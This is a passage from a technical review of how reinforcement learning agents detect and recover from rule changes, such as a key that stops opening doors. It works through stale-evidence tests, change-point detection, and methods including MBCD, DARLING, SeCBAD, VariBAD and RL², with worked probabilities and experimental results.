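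In the two-door row, the key-only agent and the committed agent both scored zero when the key broke between the doors, but wiping their memories at that moment would separate them. The committed agent would treat the second door as its first, so it would toggle twice, give up on the key and walk to the tile, as the switching agent does, and earn 0.496. The key-only agent would still score zero, since it never uses the tile.

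| Source of the loss | Key-only agent | Committed agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer route under the new rule | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Finding the new rule | 0.631 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Stale evidence | 0 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Total | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.342 |

The two agents that failed completely need different remedies. The key-only agent has to learn what the tile does. The committed agent already has the right behaviour, but its memory of the first door prevents it from using that behaviour.

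However, wiping the memory also erases knowledge that is still correct. An agent exploring a maze might remember where the tile is as well as that the key used to work. Forgetting the tile's location could hurt its performance more than forgetting the outdated rule helps, which would make the stale-evidence loss look small or even negative. A better control would remove only the evidence that no longer holds.

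### Run and Ding's protocol

Run and Ding propose a way to do this for agents with frozen weights that adapt through a record of past experience. The tester runs the agent under one rule, switches to another and, if possible, brings the first one back. Then the tester takes a situation from after the change and presents it to the agent with four different records:

1. no record at all;
2. valid evidence about the current rule;
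3. the same valid evidence plus stale evidence from before the change;
4. the agent's own record with everything before the change cut out.

The difference in return between the second and third records is the stale-evidence loss. The two records have to match in everything else, including length and format, or the agent may do worse because the third record is longer. Run and Ding suggest padding the second record with neutral material. They also advise making the stale evidence persuasive, such as a complete run that earned a high reward under the old rule, since an agent can easily ignore weak evidence.

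The tester can also vary how much evidence the agent sees before the rule change while keeping the evidence after it the same. Suppose one agent has opened 5 doors with the key before it breaks and a copy has opened 50, and both then see three failed toggles. If the copy takes much longer to leave for the tile, the old successes are slowing its adaptation. Some delay may be reasonable, because 50 successes are evidence that keys rarely break. The right comparison is with an ideal observer that has seen the same doors and knows how often keys break.

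These edits are easy when the record is text or a list of past steps. A recurrent network compresses its past into a list of numbers, so a tester can't delete a single memory. But the tester can produce a matching memory by feeding the network an alternative history, such as one where the agent walked the same route past doors that were already open.

Run and Ding also set out seven kinds of test, each meant to rule out a shortcut:

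| Test | What changes | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward switch | The reward, with the same observations and dynamics | Recognising the task from its appearance |
| Dynamics drift | The effects of actions, with the same reward | Repeating action sequences that used to work |
| Action remapping | Which action does what | Assuming that an action always means the same thing |
| Recurrence | An earlier rule returns after others | Following only recent evidence |
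| Stale-memory attack | The tester inserts convincing but outdated records | Relying on a long memory or on retrieval alone |
| Delayed feedback | The change shows only in later outcomes | Chasing immediate reward |
| Generated stream | A program schedules many different changes | Memorising a small set of hand-written changes |

No single test in the table is enough. An agent that uses only its last few observations could pass the first three but would fail on recurrence, while an agent that keeps everything might do well on recurrence but fail the stale-memory attack. Run and Ding therefore add simple baselines, including an agent that sees only recent steps, one that sees its full history and one that retrieves old records at random. They also recommend testing on schedules of changes that the agent didn't see in training.

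The pattern of results can show where an agent goes wrong. If it does well only when told where the change point is, its problem is detecting the change or selecting the right evidence. If stale evidence hardly affects it but it struggles when an old rule returns, it forgets too much. An agent that recovers fully but has high regret after every change does adapt, but it may lose too much reward in the process to be useful in practice.

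The protocol doesn't apply directly to agents that keep learning as they act, because some of their stale evidence is stored in their weights. Yang's experiment suggests how to adapt it. All three versions of the agent started from the same saved copy, including its weights and stored training data, and differed only in what they did after gravity changed. A tester could add a fourth version that had never trained under the old gravity, but it would also lack everything else the others had learned about walking.

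## Detecting a change and inferring the new rule

To recover from a rule change during an episode, an agent has to notice that something has changed, identify the new rule and act on it. It can succeed at some of these steps and fail at others. For example, it can identify the new rule correctly and still choose the wrong action. Yang's walking robot raises an alarm when its predictions go wrong, but the alarm is the same whether gravity has doubled or the motors have weakened. Nguyen and Huynh separate finding a weakened joint from estimating how much strength it has left, because a controller needs both pieces of information. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates detecting a change from deciding how to respond.

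### How many failures are enough?

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a puzzle simple enough to let us calculate when an agent should give up on a tool. The agent is in a room where one to three obstacles block the exit. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five, and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock is different, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the lock is different.

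Let v be the probability, before any attempt, that the lock has changed. After k failures with the key, the agent's belief in a changed lock should be

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ).

Suppose the agent has one attempt left, and let π be the probability that the lock has changed. The key will succeed with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better when π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The calculation is easier in odds, because each failure of the key multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five, and the agent should switch when those odds exceed 0.8.

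| Prior probability of a change (v) | Failures before switching pays | Belief one failure earlier | Belief at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 21% | 57% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 38% | 76% |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 28% | 66% |
| 0 | Never | 0% | 0% |

An agent that expects the lock to change once in a million games needs only nine failures to infer that it has changed. But an agent that assigns a change zero prior probability will never infer one, whatever evidence it sees, as in the earlier example of the jamming key.

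Zero is also the correct prior for an agent that has only trained under fixed rules. If keys sometimes jam, such an agent should keep trying the key forever. If keys never jam, a failure has probability zero under everything the agent has learned, so the formula gives 0/0 and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to do. The agent's behavior then depends on how its network extrapolates. A real network probably won't behave exactly like an agent with v = 0, but fixed-rule training doesn't push it toward a more useful value. In the puzzle, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer when the models had seldom seen it.

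A player with a correct belief can still choose badly. The scripted player that generated the models' training games switches with probability π(k), so after two failures with v = 0.05 it picks the hammer 57% of the time. On a last attempt, the player wins 47% of games this way, but it would win 57% if it always picked the hammer.

The puzzle tests rule identification. The lock's rule may differ from the one the agent learned in earlier games, but it stays the same throughout each game. If the key could instead break mid-episode, with a 5% chance before each use as in the earlier example, an agent that had just opened a door would put the probability of a broken key at 21% after one failure, 62% after two and 90% after three. The puzzle's corresponding figures are 21%, 57% and 87%. The last two are slightly lower because the lock cannot change between attempts.

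### False alarms and delay

An agent that waits for more failures before concluding that the rule has changed raises fewer false alarms but reacts more slowly. A working key that jams one time in five will fail twice in a row 4% of the time and five times in a row 0.03% of the time. Each extra failure the agent waits for makes a false alarm five times less likely but takes one more attempt when the key is broken.

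Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, manage this trade-off with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a test that dates from 1954. Let p₀ be the probability of an observation under the old rule and p₁ its probability under the new one. At each step the agent computes

Lₜ = log(p₁ / p₀)

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ), starting from W₀ = 0,

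and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a good key fails 20% of the time and a worn key fails 80% of the time. Each failure adds log 4, or about 1.39, to W, and each success subtracts the same amount. W can't fall below zero, so a thousand successes before the change leave it no lower than two or three would. An agent that added up all its evidence without this floor would need about a thousand failures to outweigh those successes.

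Setting h = log(1/α) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, which means that false alarms come at least 1/α observations apart on average. When α is small, the worst-case average delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(1/α) / D.

D is the information per observation, the average of Lₜ after the change. Applied to the key, the formula gives these delays:

| Fault | Information per use | Delay, one false alarm per 1,000 uses | Delay, one per 1,000,000 uses |
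|---|---|---|---|
| Key never works | 1.61 | 4.3 uses | 8.6 uses |
| Key fails 80% of the time | 0.83 | 8.3 uses | 16.6 uses |
| Key fails 40% of the time | 0.10 | 66 uses | 132 uses |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. A subtle fault increases the delay much more, because each use of the key provides little evidence. For small α, no other detector does much better by this measure. The delay counts only informative observations, and an agent that walks 30 steps between doors learns nothing about the key on the way.

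CUSUM doesn't need a prior probability of change, but it needs p₀ and p₁, which a learning agent rarely knows. Yang avoids needing them by monitoring the prediction error of the robot's learned model. The detector takes a reading every 100 frames and compares it with the previous 100 readings. It converts the difference to standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running sum that can't go below zero. It signals a change when the sum exceeds 8.

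In three runs, detection took between 200 and 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarms. The moving baseline matters because a robot's prediction error also changes as it learns, and a detector with a fixed baseline could mistake this for a change in the world. But the moving baseline also adjusts to slow changes, so the detector could miss a key that jams a little more often each day.

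### MBCD: choosing from a library of models

Alegre and colleagues built CUSUM into an algorithm called MBCD, which keeps a library of the contexts it has met. Each entry contains a policy and five neural networks that together predict the next state and reward. At every step, MBCD does the following:

1. It compares how well each model in the library predicted the latest observation with how well the current model did, and updates a CUSUM statistic for each.
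2. It updates one more statistic for the possibility that none of the models is right. This one rises when an observation is too many standard deviations from the current model's prediction (about two, in the robot experiments).
3. If any statistic passes the threshold, it switches to the context with the highest one. If that is the "none of these" option, it adds a new model to the library and starts its policy as a copy of the current one.

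It then continues to train the current model and policy, using both real experience and experience that the model simulates.

MBCD used a threshold of 100 for a simulated running robot, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. A dead key would have to fail 63 times to reach that threshold. Yet MBCD detected changes in the robot's environment within a few steps, because a wrong model mispredicts many of the robot's 17 measurements at once.

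MBCD controlled a robot that faced wind, faulty joints and new target speeds. Performance fell when the robot first met most of these changes, because MBCD had to learn a new model and policy. When similar conditions returned, it switched to the right policy almost immediately. After an initial training period, it nearly matched an oracle even when the context changed every 25 steps. This shows that MBCD can quickly recognise rules it already knows, but it takes far longer than 25 steps to learn a new one.

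MBCD never created a separate model for wind, because wind barely changed how the robot moved, so the robot lost little reward. MBCD also needs a warm-up period in each new context before its statistics are meaningful. Alegre and colleagues consider some warm-up unavoidable, because if contexts can change arbitrarily fast, one can construct cases in which every method fails.

### DARLING: restarting with a guarantee

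MBCD's guarantees cover how quickly it detects a change, and they assume accurate models. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proves a limit on how much reward an agent loses overall. Its method wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it when the rules change. The rules change between episodes, so DARLING doesn't address changes within an episode, such as a key that breaks halfway through.

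At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and it uses the data only to look for changes, not to train the agent. For each combination of state, action and step number, it keeps a list of the rewards received and a record of which state came next. A statistical test checks each list for a shift in its average. If any test finds one, DARLING wipes the lists and restarts the learner from scratch.

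The random episodes are necessary because a good learner gradually stops taking actions that seem inferior. If one of those actions later became the best, the learner might never find out.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, the total shortfall from the best policy in each episode grows no faster than about

√(S × A × H³ × N × T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate of growth. Under this bound, four times as many changes double the loss. If the number of changes stays fixed while the number of episodes grows, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

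The guarantee mainly requires that changes be far enough apart for the tests to collect sufficient data, and that random actions reach every state reasonably often. The second condition would be hard to meet in a long row of cells, where random moves would seldom bring a key to a door. In practice, DARLING seems to tolerate violations. It earned more reward than all the competing algorithms in ten test environments, with up to 659 changes on average over 50,000 episodes, even though almost all of these experiments violated the conditions.

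MASTER, an earlier rival method, also needs no advance knowledge of the changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in its proof and calculated that its detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could signal a change. A theoretical guarantee can therefore be of very little use for predicting how an agent will perform in any realistic amount of time.

Restarting may not be worthwhile even after a real change, if too little time remains. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, build this into their rule for restarting. They divide the remaining time into n periods, each about as long as the agent first took to learn. The agent restarts if

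n × current reward < reward while learning + (n − 1) × best reward so far,

where each reward is the total for one period. If the agent now earns 50 per period, earned 20 while learning and has earned 100 at its best, restarting pays only if at least two periods remain.

### FANS-RL: tracking a hidden factor at every step

*Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces FANS-RL, a method that adapts to rule changes without a separate step to detect them. It represents the current rules as a short list of numbers called change factors. In the basic version, a recurrent network estimates these factors at every step from the history, and another network uses their previous values to predict how they will change. The policy receives the estimates along with the state, so it can adjust gradually as the estimates change.

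FANS-RL also learns which factors affect which parts of the environment. In the row of cells, one factor might represent whether the key works. It would affect the door but not the agent's position, so if the key broke, the agent would still know how to walk. The method then discards any factors and parts of the state that do not affect reward. In tests that removed one component at a time, this separation into factors contributed most to performance.

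In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, FANS-RL's best average return was 18.01, compared with 12.45 for the strongest alternative, but the hole moved only between episodes. Feng and colleagues assume that abrupt changes within an episode come at the same steps every time, and the algorithm updates its factors for such changes only at those steps. These experiments therefore don't show whether FANS-RL can notice an abrupt change at an unexpected moment.

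The learned map of influences also limits which rules FANS-RL can represent. A change factor can switch off a connection in the map but can't add a new one. If the tile never affected the door during training, FANS-RL could represent that the key had stopped working, but not that the tile had started working.

### SeCBAD: how long has this rule held?

Chen and colleagues designed the SeCBAD algorithm for rules that stay fixed for a segment of an episode and then change. It jointly estimates the current rule and how long that rule has been in force, which helps the agent decide how much of its history to trust. If the current rule has probably held for 12 steps, any older evidence is probably out of date.

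Let ℓₜ be the number of steps for which the current rule has held at step t. SeCBAD updates the probability of each possible length i as follows:

P(ℓₜ = i, hₜ) = Σₖ P(ℓₜ₋₁ = k, hₜ₋₁) × P(ℓₜ = i | ℓₜ₋₁ = k) × P(new observation | the i − 1 steps before it)

Here h is the history. The first factor is the result from the previous step. The second is the prior chance that the rule continues or changes. Since the length either grows by one or goes back to 1, most terms in the sum are zero. The last factor measures how well the new observation fits the data from the current segment alone. Dividing by the total over all lengths turns the results into probabilities.

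SeCBAD then estimates the rule separately for each possible length and takes a weighted average:

belief in rule c = Σᵢ P(ℓₜ = i | hₜ) × P(c | the last i steps)

For example, suppose the environment has a 10% chance of redrawing the rule before each toggle, with the key rule and the tile rule equally likely. A working key jams one time in five. The key opens a door, then starts to fail.

| Failures since the last success | Probability that the current segment includes that success | Belief in the tile rule |
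|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 61% |
| 3 | 9% | 88% |

The earlier successes stay in memory, but they count for less as it becomes more likely that they belong to an old segment.

With two known rules and a constant chance of change, an agent could calculate the same beliefs without tracking how long the current rule has lasted. This length becomes useful when the agent has to estimate something like a target direction from many noisy steps, because it determines which steps to include in the estimate. Tracking it also allows the chance of a change to depend on it.

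The full SeCBAD algorithm uses neural networks to estimate the rule and predict the observations. It simplifies the calculation by using only the most probable length instead of the weighted average. Sampling a length at random gave very similar results.

### SeCBAD's experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested the idea in a 4 × 5 grid, where one hidden goal cell pays a reward more often than the other cells and moves from time to time. They compared SeCBAD's beliefs about the goal's location with those of an agent that assumes the goal never moves. Both agents followed the same path and used exact formulas instead of neural networks. SeCBAD's belief stayed close to the true location, while the other agent adjusted more slowly because new evidence first had to outweigh the evidence from before the move. This illustration covered a single case and measured the agents' beliefs, not the rewards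 they earned.

The next tests used five tasks with simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the target direction, speed or location changed during an episode. SeCBAD scored highest. Its lead over a general recurrent agent was clear on the tasks that require evidence from several steps. The recurrent agent did fairly well on the two tasks where a single step reveals the target. In one episode with changing directions, SeCBAD's robot turned to follow each new direction, while the other agents stayed near one spot.

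The comparison by Chen and colleagues included a method labelled FANS-RL, but according to the appendix, they used a modified version of another algorithm, VariBAD, to represent methods that track the context at every step. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the original FANS-RL would perform.

The last experiment simulated video calls over a network whose capacity changed. The agent had to estimate the available bandwidth from measurements such as delay and packet loss. SeCBAD outperformed the other methods and came very close to an oracle that could see the hidden network conditions. This result supports the method in a more practical setting, although it comes from a simulator and only three training runs per method.

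### Why VariBAD averages old and new rules

*VariBAD* (2019) introduced an algorithm that learns to identify a hidden task. A recurrent network turns the history into a belief about the task, and the policy acts on this belief and the current state. Only this belief changes during a test, much like the hidden state in RL² (*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*). In a grid world with a hidden goal, VariBAD explored almost as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. From the third attempt on, it matched an agent that knew the goal.

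It struggles with rule changes because of how it learns to form beliefs. During training, a second network, the decoder, uses the belief at each step to reconstruct the entire episode, including future steps. This works well if the task never changes, because a correct belief about the task then applies to every step.

VariBAD learns its belief about the rule by reconstructing the whole episode. If the episode has five equal segments with different rules, a correct belief about the current rule explains only a fifth of it, so VariBAD can reduce its average error by forming a compromise between the rules. For a robot that has to walk north and then east, the compromise might be a belief that the direction is north-east throughout, which is wrong in both segments. SeCBAD avoids this by reconstructing only the current segment.

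Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by lengthening the episodes from 100 to 500 steps while keeping the average segment length the same. VariBAD's reward per step fell as the number of segments grew, while SeCBAD's hardly changed. Because the average segment length was constant, the speed of the rule changes alone can't explain VariBAD's drop.

### Wrong priors and unforeseen rules

SeCBAD needs a prior for how often rules change. Chen and colleagues compared a rough prior, a constant chance of 1 in 80 per step, with a more accurate one and found little difference in performance. This may be because robots get a lot of evidence from each step. Underestimating the chance of a change by a factor of m delays detection by roughly log(m) divided by the information per observation. In the lock puzzle, a prior that is 50 times too low leads to two or three extra failures before the agent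 detects the change. For a robot whose observations are ten times as informative, the delay is less than one step.

An agent can also be wrong about the noise. Suppose it thinks working keys jam 20% of the time, but they actually jam 50% of the time. With v = 0.05, it will switch after two failures, when it believes there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, although the true chance is 17%. A working key will also jam twice in a row 25% of the time, instead of the 4% the agent expects. *BAPR* (2026), a more recent method for robot control, deliberately softens both its prior and its evidence, and uses the resulting belief to guide decisions rather than as a calibrated probability.

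Unforeseen rules are harder to infer. Suppose the key and the tile both stop working and only a new lever opens the door. An agent that considers only the key rule and the tile rule will interpret every failure of the key as evidence for the tile rule. SeCBAD and VariBAD can represent more varied rules, but they learn to recognise them from the contexts they encounter in training.

MBCD's "none of these" test lets the agent detect a change without knowing the new rule. In a maze experiment with contexts unlike those in training, MBCD recovered after adapting briefly, while two methods that relied on earlier training did poorly. But MBCD still has to learn the new rule from experience, and an episode may end before it does.

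### Changes that only exploration reveals

All of these methods depend on the agent's actions producing evidence. For example, an agent might switch to the tile after the key breaks. If the key later starts working again and the tile still works, the agent will never see evidence of the change if it only uses the tile, even though using the key would save it many long walks.

The agent should check the key when it believes that a repair is likely enough. If a toggle takes one step, a working key opens the door 80% of the time and success saves a 20-step walk, the threshold is about 6%. A policy that acts on a belief can learn to make such checks if training rewards them. DARLING makes them compulsory. But Gerogiannis and colleagues note that there are some changes that no algorithm can detect, because no available action would produce the necessary data.

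Nguyen and Huynh designed a more targeted approach for the dormant faults described earlier, such as a weak joint that a robot seldom uses. The robot makes small test movements and compares its response with those expected from a healthy joint and a faulty one. It chooses the tests that should most improve its later decisions for the effort they take. To locate the fault, it sorts each response into a broad category. It updates its estimate of a joint's remaining strength only if the category indicates a fault in that joint, so a poor model of fault severity can't cause it to identify the wrong joint.

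The robot then has to act on an uncertain estimate. If a joint is known to have half its normal strength, doubling the command corrects the problem. If half strength and full strength are equally likely, the single multiplier that minimises the expected squared error is 1.2. The robot prepares such corrections before it receives its next task. If it can't be confident that the corrected policy will do well enough on that task, it uses a safe fallback instead.

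## Adapting through memory or by learning while acting

Most of the methods above include a component designed to detect changes or track the current rule. Agents can also adapt without one. Some keep their weights fixed and rely on a memory they learned to use during training. Others keep adjusting their weights, or a learned model of the world, as they act.

### RL²: learning in the hidden state

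Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used an ordinary RL algorithm to train a recurrent network that could then learn new tasks by itself. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an MDP at random and clear the network's hidden state.
2. Run several episodes in that MDP without clearing the hidden state again. At each step, the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended.
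3. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward over all of these episodes.

Adding up the reward over several episodes encourages the network to explore. In one task, the agent looks for a target in a maze that stays the same across the episodes. A thorough search reduces the reward in the first episode, but afterwards the agent can go straight to the target.

On bandit problems, the trained network came close to algorithms that experts had designed for them. Over 500 pulls with 50 arms, it earned an average total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index (a near-optimal method) and 249.6 for random choices. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one RL had found. In random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, RL² beat every hand-designed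 method over 10 episodes but fell slightly behind several of them over 100.

In these experiments, the MDP never changes until the network's hidden state is cleared, so the network is trained only to identify the rules. It loses no reward by treating what it first learns as permanent. But the algorithm doesn't require the MDP to stay fixed. A designer could sample a new MDP partway through a lifetime without clearing the hidden state, and the same training would then reward the network for revising what it had learned.

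### A robot hand whose physics changes

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) tested a recurrent policy by making changes in the middle of a run. The policy learned in simulation, under physical conditions that became more varied as it improved. In each of 10,000 test runs, the simulated hand had to flip a cube 50 times, and the researchers interfered after the 10th and 30th flips.

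Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time per flip fell to about 4 seconds over the run. The weights were fixed, so the improvement had to come from the hidden state. The researchers then tried three kinds of interference.

Wiping the memory slowed the next flip, but the policy then sped up again. The hand almost never dropped the cube, partly because it was already holding the cube in a good position.

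When the researchers redrew the physics but left the memory intact, the hand again slowed down temporarily, but this time it failed more often. OpenAI says this was probably because the policy made movements that suited the old physics. Outdated information in memory seems to have caused the extra failures, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the physics stayed the same when the researchers wiped the memory. Isolating it would have required another condition in which they redrew the physics and wiped the memory at the same time.

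Failures jumped when a random joint was disabled and then gradually declined, but the hand never quite caught up with hands that had a disabled joint from the beginning. OpenAI suggests that the hidden state may have "locked in" some information from before the fault, or that the policy may have had less time to learn about the fault, since the other hands had at least ten more flips of experience with it. Comparing the hands after equal numbers of flips with a faulty joint would help separate these explanations.

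The researchers also trained a small network to predict the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory. Its predictions of whether the cube was larger than average were barely better than chance at the start of a run, but more than 80% were correct later in the run. For mass, its accuracy was only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

These results are good evidence of recovery within one episode. The reported flip times come only from runs that reached all 50 flips. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise the hardest runs would drop out of the average and the hand would seem to speed up even if it had learned nothing. But the times describe only the successful runs, so we also need the failure rates to judge how much a change hurt performance.

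### Transformers that learn from their context window

A transformer can replace the recurrent network. It keeps a record of past steps in its context window rather than compressing them into a hidden state. When it chooses an action, it calculates how much each part of that record should count. If the record improves the agent's later actions while the network's weights stay fixed, researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

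Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to play Frozen Lake, one of the grid worlds in NS-Gym. The model never saw the map, so it had to learn by trial and error where the goal and holes were. The training data came from 250 maps. Each context window contained a long series of episodes, and the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes to train the model to adapt.

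On new maps of similar size, the model reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes, and its score improved by about 900% with experience. Rentschler and Roberts then changed the map without notice after 30 episodes, moving the holes, start and goal and sometimes changing the grid size. The model's score, averaged over 50 runs, dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level.

This is rule revision because the model's record still contained evidence about the old map. But the map changed at a reset, and recovery took many episodes. An agent that must recover within the current episode would need to do so much faster.

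Rentschler and Roberts conclude that the model prioritizes recent experience. That would explain the recovery, but the test doesn't show whether the model can also use older experience when it becomes relevant again, because the first map never returns. They also didn't compare the model with one whose context window was emptied when the map changed. Such a model might have recovered just as quickly.

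The model had more trouble with exploration. It usually avoided the holes but often walked in loops until time ran out, without finding the goal. To get good results, Rentschler and Roberts had to make it act randomly at first and then reduce the share of random actions over 20 episodes.

One likely cause is that training credited an action only for reward in the same episode, but exploring an unfamiliar part of the map may lead to reward only in the next one. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) provides some evidence for this, also from Frozen Lake. When actions received credit for reward in later episodes, a meta-trained agent's average reward rose from 0.408 to 0.670. Even then, the agent closed only 55.2% of the gap between random play and winning every time. Shortening its context window lowered its score.

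### What makes a piece of evidence valid

An agent with a long record needs to know which parts of it still apply. Run and Ding define this by asking whether a piece of evidence c helps the agent act well now. Leaving out some notation, its value at time t is

νₜ(c) = E[Q | C] − E[Q | C without c],

where C is everything in the agent's record and Q is the return it can expect from here on. If the value is positive, the evidence helps. If it is negative, the agent would do better without it.

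In the row with two doors, the committed agent's memory of using the key has a value of −0.496 once the key breaks, which is the negative of the earlier stale-evidence loss. If the key still works, the agent opens the second door with or without the memory, so the memory's value is 0.

By this definition, evidence doesn't become invalid just because it is old, and it can become valid again if an old rule returns. A memory's value also depends on the agent. For the switching agent, the same memory has a value of 0 even when the key is broken.

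Measuring one memory at a time can be misleading. Suppose the committed agent has opened two doors with the key before the key breaks at a third. If we delete either memory, the other is still enough to make the agent trust the key. Each memory gets a value of 0 when tested alone, even though deleting both would help. A tester should also remove related memories together.

### Training on evidence that stops being valid

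Run and Ding's main advice about training follows from this definition. If old evidence stays reliable throughout training, training gives an agent no incentive to learn when to stop relying on it. They suggest checking whether the training data include cases where useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether the agent is rewarded for changing its behaviour in response.

This check has to apply to individual context windows. A dataset might cover a million tasks and still fail if each window contains evidence about only one. The model would learn to identify tasks but would never see new evidence conflict with old. Run and Ding recommend putting old and new evidence in the same window and making the right action depend on the difference. In some cases, the right action should differ from both the most common action in the window and the action that once earned the highest reward.

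The windows that Rentschler and Roberts used pass this check because they contain several maps, but the lifetimes in the original RL² experiments fail it. The same problem can affect *algorithm distillation*, which trains a transformer to imitate the recorded progress of another learning algorithm. If that algorithm only ever learned fixed tasks, the old successes in its records remain good examples to follow.

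### Training results on the two-tool puzzle

Including such cases may not be enough. In the puzzle with the key and the hammer in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the effect of RL depended on how often the recorded games the models first learned from showed a timely switch to the hammer.

When the games contained enough timely switches, RL moved the models towards the better choice. After the key failed once, RL lowered the probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10% when the lock had a 5% chance of being changed, and raised it from 67% to 84% when the chance was 30%. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

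RL failed to teach timely switching when the recorded games rarely contained it. Models learned to switch in 9 out of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts when the games showed a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, they learned it in none of 90 runs, and RL reduced the small probability they initially gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

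The reason is that the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards from a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups predicted which runs would succeed. A run with about 10 expected groups had a 10% chance of learning to switch, a run with 35 had a 50% chance, and a run with 80 had a 90% chance.

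For example, suppose 5% of chests have a changed lock, and each attempt at one of these chests has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning. With 102,400 attempts, we could try 400 chests 256 times each or 25,600 chests 4 times each. With 400 chests, 20 have changed locks, and nearly all of those produce a group with at least one win, so we get about 20 such groups. With 25,600 chests, 1,280 have changed locks, and about 8% of those produce a group with at least one win, so we get about 99. In the experiments, 1 in 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with 9 in 10 with groups of 4.

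More training can also solve the problem. At a level of rarity where no run had learned to switch, 15 out of 20 runs learned to when given four or eight times as many attempts. What a model learned could also carry over to rules it hadn't practised. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

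This suggests that a designer should check both how often the rules change in training and how often the agent succeeds with the new behaviour. If the key breaks in half of all episodes but the agent never steps on the tile, those episodes can't teach it to use the tile. The evidence comes from small models in a very simple world, where each lock's rule stays the same for the whole game, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

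### Updating a model at every step

The second route changes the network's weights while the agent acts. This is usually slow, because a network needs a lot of data to learn something new. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) made it fast by training a network so that a small update would be enough to adapt.

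Their network predicts how a robot will move. Training produces a set of starting weights, θ*, and a step size, ψ. At every time step, the robot then does the following:

1. It adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the last M time steps:

   θ′ = θ* + ψ × (gradient of the average log-probability of those M steps).

2. It uses the adjusted network to plan a short sequence of actions, and carries out the first.
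3. It records what happened, throws away θ′ and goes back to θ*.

Training here looks for weights that predict the next K steps well *after* an update on the previous M, whereas ordinary training would look for weights that predict well on average. The training objective makes a big difference. When Nagabandi and colleagues updated an ordinarily trained network at every step, it did worse in the tests with sudden changes than the same network with no updates.

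One simulated test disabled a leg of a four-legged robot in the middle of a run, and another switched which joint was disabled on a two-legged robot. The method outperformed the alternatives in both tests. On the four-legged robot, it also beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. The robot adapted in less than a second, so it clearly recovered within the episode.

Each training run had one joint or leg fault, which stayed the same throughout. This seems to contradict Run and Ding's advice, but the method has a built-in way of dealing with stale evidence. It uses only the last M steps, so anything older has no effect on the weights. Unlike an agent with a long memory, it doesn't have to learn what to ignore.

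The method also forgets things that are still true. Suppose it controlled the agent in the row of cells, with M = 8 and the tile ten steps from the door. The agent toggles the dead key and sets off for the tile. Eight steps later, the method no longer uses the failed toggle, so the model again predicts that the key works, and the agent turns back. A walking robot avoids this problem because a missing leg affects almost every step it takes.

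Nagabandi and colleagues also tested the method on a small real robot with six legs. They collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf. Updating the model made little difference on these surfaces. But the robot followed its path much better with this method than with the alternatives when it had lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, none of which it had experienced in training. They describe mid-run failures only for the simulated robots, so the tests on the real robot are better evidence that the method handles unfamiliar conditions than that it handles sudden changes.

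The two routes overlap. A second version of the method replaces the gradient update with a recurrent network that updates its hidden state. This version did better than the first when a longer history was useful, but worse overall.

### Continuing to train after a change

Other agents keep their weight updates, so what they learn can accumulate. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) studied how such agents recover, partly with the NovGrid environments described earlier. One experiment compared eleven exploration methods by training agents for 5 million steps and then changing which key opened the door. NoisyNets, which adds randomness to the network's weights, was among the best at adapting.

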